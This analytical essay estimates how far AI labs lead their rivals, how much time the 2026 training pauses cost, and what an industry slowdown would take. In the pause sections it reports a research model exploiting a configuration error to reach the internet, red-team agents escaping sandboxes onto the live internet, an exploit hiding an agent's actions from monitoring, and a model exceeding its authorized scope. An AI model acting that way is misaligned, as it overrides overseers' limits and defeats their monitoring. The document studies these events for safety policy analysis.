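On cyber tasks, leading open-weight models appear to trail closed models by four to seven months. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. In AISI's 2025 tests, the gap was six to ten months. AISI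 warns that these results don't carry over to other capabilities, and that future open-weight models may not match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

Later tests suggest that those jumps did open a gap. When the British and American government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on cyber.

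### How quickly a rival with less compute can follow

Another way to estimate a lead is to measure catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls once some model has reached it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, estimates this rate from models released between 2023 and 2025. For each capability level, it fits a line through the models that had reached that level with the least training compute at the time of their release. The compute needed fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how the levels are combined. Its forecast for the next year is about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

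A rival that trains with a tenth of the leader's compute, and doesn't add any, would reach the leader's present level once the compute needed for that level has fallen tenfold. If it falls 20-fold a year, that takes about nine months. At the low end of the interval for that rate, it takes 40 months, and at the high end, 5 months.

Two models in Epoch AI's data allow a rough check of MIRI's range. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored almost the same as GPT-5 on the Capabilities Index 260 days later, with an estimated one-seventh of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given score falls about 15-fold a year, which is close to the bottom of the range, but Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative.

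Catch-up progress may be slower than these numbers suggest. Later models are probably better tuned to the benchmarks, and many use more compute when answering, which can make up for less training. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten.

### Why a benchmark gap is not the lead in the models

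The lead in takeoff models includes the leader's unreleased AI systems, but benchmarks mostly cover released ones. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI restarted a training run for future versions of GPT-6 Astra, six days before it released Astra. Anyone measuring OpenAI's lead that week from released systems would have missed at least one generation.

If a company withholds a model but keeps using it for research, its score stays flat, so its measured lead can shrink while its real position improves. Epoch AI names unreleased models as one reason its four-month figure may be too low. Rivals may also be withholding models, so a leader can't be sure how much of its lead it could give up in a slowdown.

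Gaps between released models also measure past progress. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a different index, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model scored 60. The time GLM's developers would need to gain those nine points depends on their own pace, which could change a lot within months during a takeoff.

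A benchmark average is also a rough measure of how well AI does AI research, which drives takeoff. A rival's models could match the leader's on exams and coding puzzles and still be well behind at running experiments, or the reverse.

For a company like OpenAI, the nearest rival is usually another American company with closed models. A reasonable guess for its lead over that rival is a few weeks to a few months, which is at or below the low end of the range in Greenblatt's Plan C. The lead over open-weight models matters more for a group of leading companies that slow down together.

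### What the companies paused

OpenAI's first pause of the summer was small. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI suspended internal access to the model and used the failures to build new tests.

The break-in at Hugging Face led to a larger pause. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this later phase of training, models practice tasks and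 earn rewards.

OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. The run restarted on August 28, after the company had set stricter safety and security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). If the hold began in late July, it lasted about a month. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September. Meanwhile, smaller-scale training and other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI moved safety and alignment projects to its more secure systems first, so for a while the pause was a little like a diversion.

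The September pause was wider. After a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and all tool use by its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on October 1, after 11 days.

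Some AI agents kept working during those 11 days. OpenAI had teams of them try to break out of its research environments, and they escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws before restarting, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI also barred internet access. In a separate pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research had found an exploit that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

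In late September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. This delayed a product but not necessarily research. By October 28 the company had released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model two steps below Astra in its range (Willison 2026).

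Anthropic's pause was also partial. In mid-August, the company published a 186-page risk report and argued that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary while its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. On August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations. The statements are compatible because a company can stop some kinds of training and keep improving the same model with others.

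| Pause | What stopped | What continued | How long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Smaller-scale training, other research, product work | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, largest planned run | That run | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Until August 28, perhaps a month |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Security tests by AI agents; probably work on weaker models | 11 days |
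| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release | Release of a smaller GPT-6.1 model | Shelved in late September |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments, external cyber evaluations | Probably other training | Several weeks |
| Pause in the models | All research and training | Nothing | As long as the modeler chooses |

### How much time the pauses cost

If both of OpenAI's main pauses had stopped everything, they would have added 25 days. This is close to the month Kokotajlo's audience thought a company would give up, although that guess was about a company that had fully automated its AI research.

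The real delay was probably shorter, because research continued through the summer pause. The AI Futures Project's training equation shows roughly what difference this makes. Suppose a company stops all training for two weeks while its researchers keep improving the software at the normal pace. It loses two weeks' worth of additions to effective compute. That loss is a fixed amount, while effective compute keeps growing, so the company falls behind by

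$$\text{delay after the pause} = \text{length of pause} \times \frac{E_{\text{at the pause}}}{E_{\text{now}}}$$

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it doubles in about 3.6 months. The company is then only one week behind, and after a year it is about a day and a half behind. A full pause of the same length would leave it two weeks behind indefinitely.

The equation underestimates the delay in one respect, because it assumes that pausing training leaves other research unaffected. Newer models help with that research, so stopping their training slows it too. OpenAI's September pause would have slowed research more than a pause in training alone, since it also stopped the company from using its best models as researchers with tools. The 11-day pause may therefore have caused a delay closer to the full 11 days.

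The new monitoring might delay progress as much as the pauses. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses extra compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute it covers. If a company monitored all its AI researchers this way and its compute were fixed, the same chips would do about a sixth less work. With Davidson and Houlden's median elasticity of 0.3, software progress would be about 5% slower. If the 20% overhead applied to all research and development compute, progress would be about 13% slower, according to the compute-cut formula with an ε of 0.5 and a β of 1. Over a year, the company would lose between three and seven weeks of progress. The higher figure is probably an overestimate, because most training doesn't need this kind of monitoring.

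Any gain by rivals would be hard to detect. The uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro's score on the Capabilities Index is about 12 points wide, more than the average gap between open-weight and closed models, so a delay of two or three weeks wouldn't show. Anthropic had also stopped some of its training over the summer, so at least one close rival wasn't going at full speed. OpenAI still released Astra on September 3, built on its largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The run it had held back was for later versions, so any effect would appear in those.

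### When companies say they will pause

In February 2026, Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control (Axios, *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

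This condition is partly justified, since a company with no lead gains no time by pausing alone. But even without a lead, a company can have reason to pause and let rivals overtake it, because a pause can also prevent harm from its own models. Both companies were trying to prevent such harm in 2026. OpenAI paused because its agents had broken out, and the size of its lead seems to have played little part.

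The condition would also rarely be met if "significant" means more than a few months. Anthropic and OpenAI were less than a point apart on the index in June. Because neither can see the other's unreleased models, a company that wanted to continue could nearly always argue that its lead was too small.

OpenAI has adopted a narrower rule that doesn't depend on what rivals do. When its monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are alerted. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule could stop a single run quickly, but it isn't meant to slow the whole company.

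### What "an extra year or two" would take

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace across the industry in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, hoping to gain "an extra year or two". His three proposed steps are outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it. Embedded evaluators don't slow development by themselves, but they could help companies check whether others are keeping to an agreed pace.

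No company could gain that much time alone against a rival on the same path, because it would need a lead of a year or two. The longest any company has led Epoch AI's index since GPT-4 is about seven months. OpenAI held that lead in 2025 with o3 and its successors, until Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook them in November.

If the whole industry slowed down together, the cut it needed would depend on how long takeoff would otherwise last. At the AI Futures Project's estimate of six times slower for a tenfold cut in compute, the figures are roughly these:

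| Takeoff at constant compute | Compute cut for an extra year | Compute cut for two extra years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | 12-fold | 27-fold |
| 12 months | 2.4-fold | 4-fold |

The pauses of 2026 were far smaller than the cuts in the table. Even the smallest cut would require every company to idle more than half of its research and development compute for two years, or move it to work that doesn't advance capabilities.

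Chinese developers would also limit the time gained by an agreement among American companies alone. If the Chinese developers are four to seven months behind and have as much compute, the limit is four to seven months. With a third of that compute, they would take longer to cross the window themselves, and the limit for a two-month takeoff would be seven to ten months. With a tenth, it would be 14 to 17 months, which is within Amodei's range. To gain the full two years, the American companies would need the Chinese developers to join the agreement or to have about a twentieth of their normal compute.
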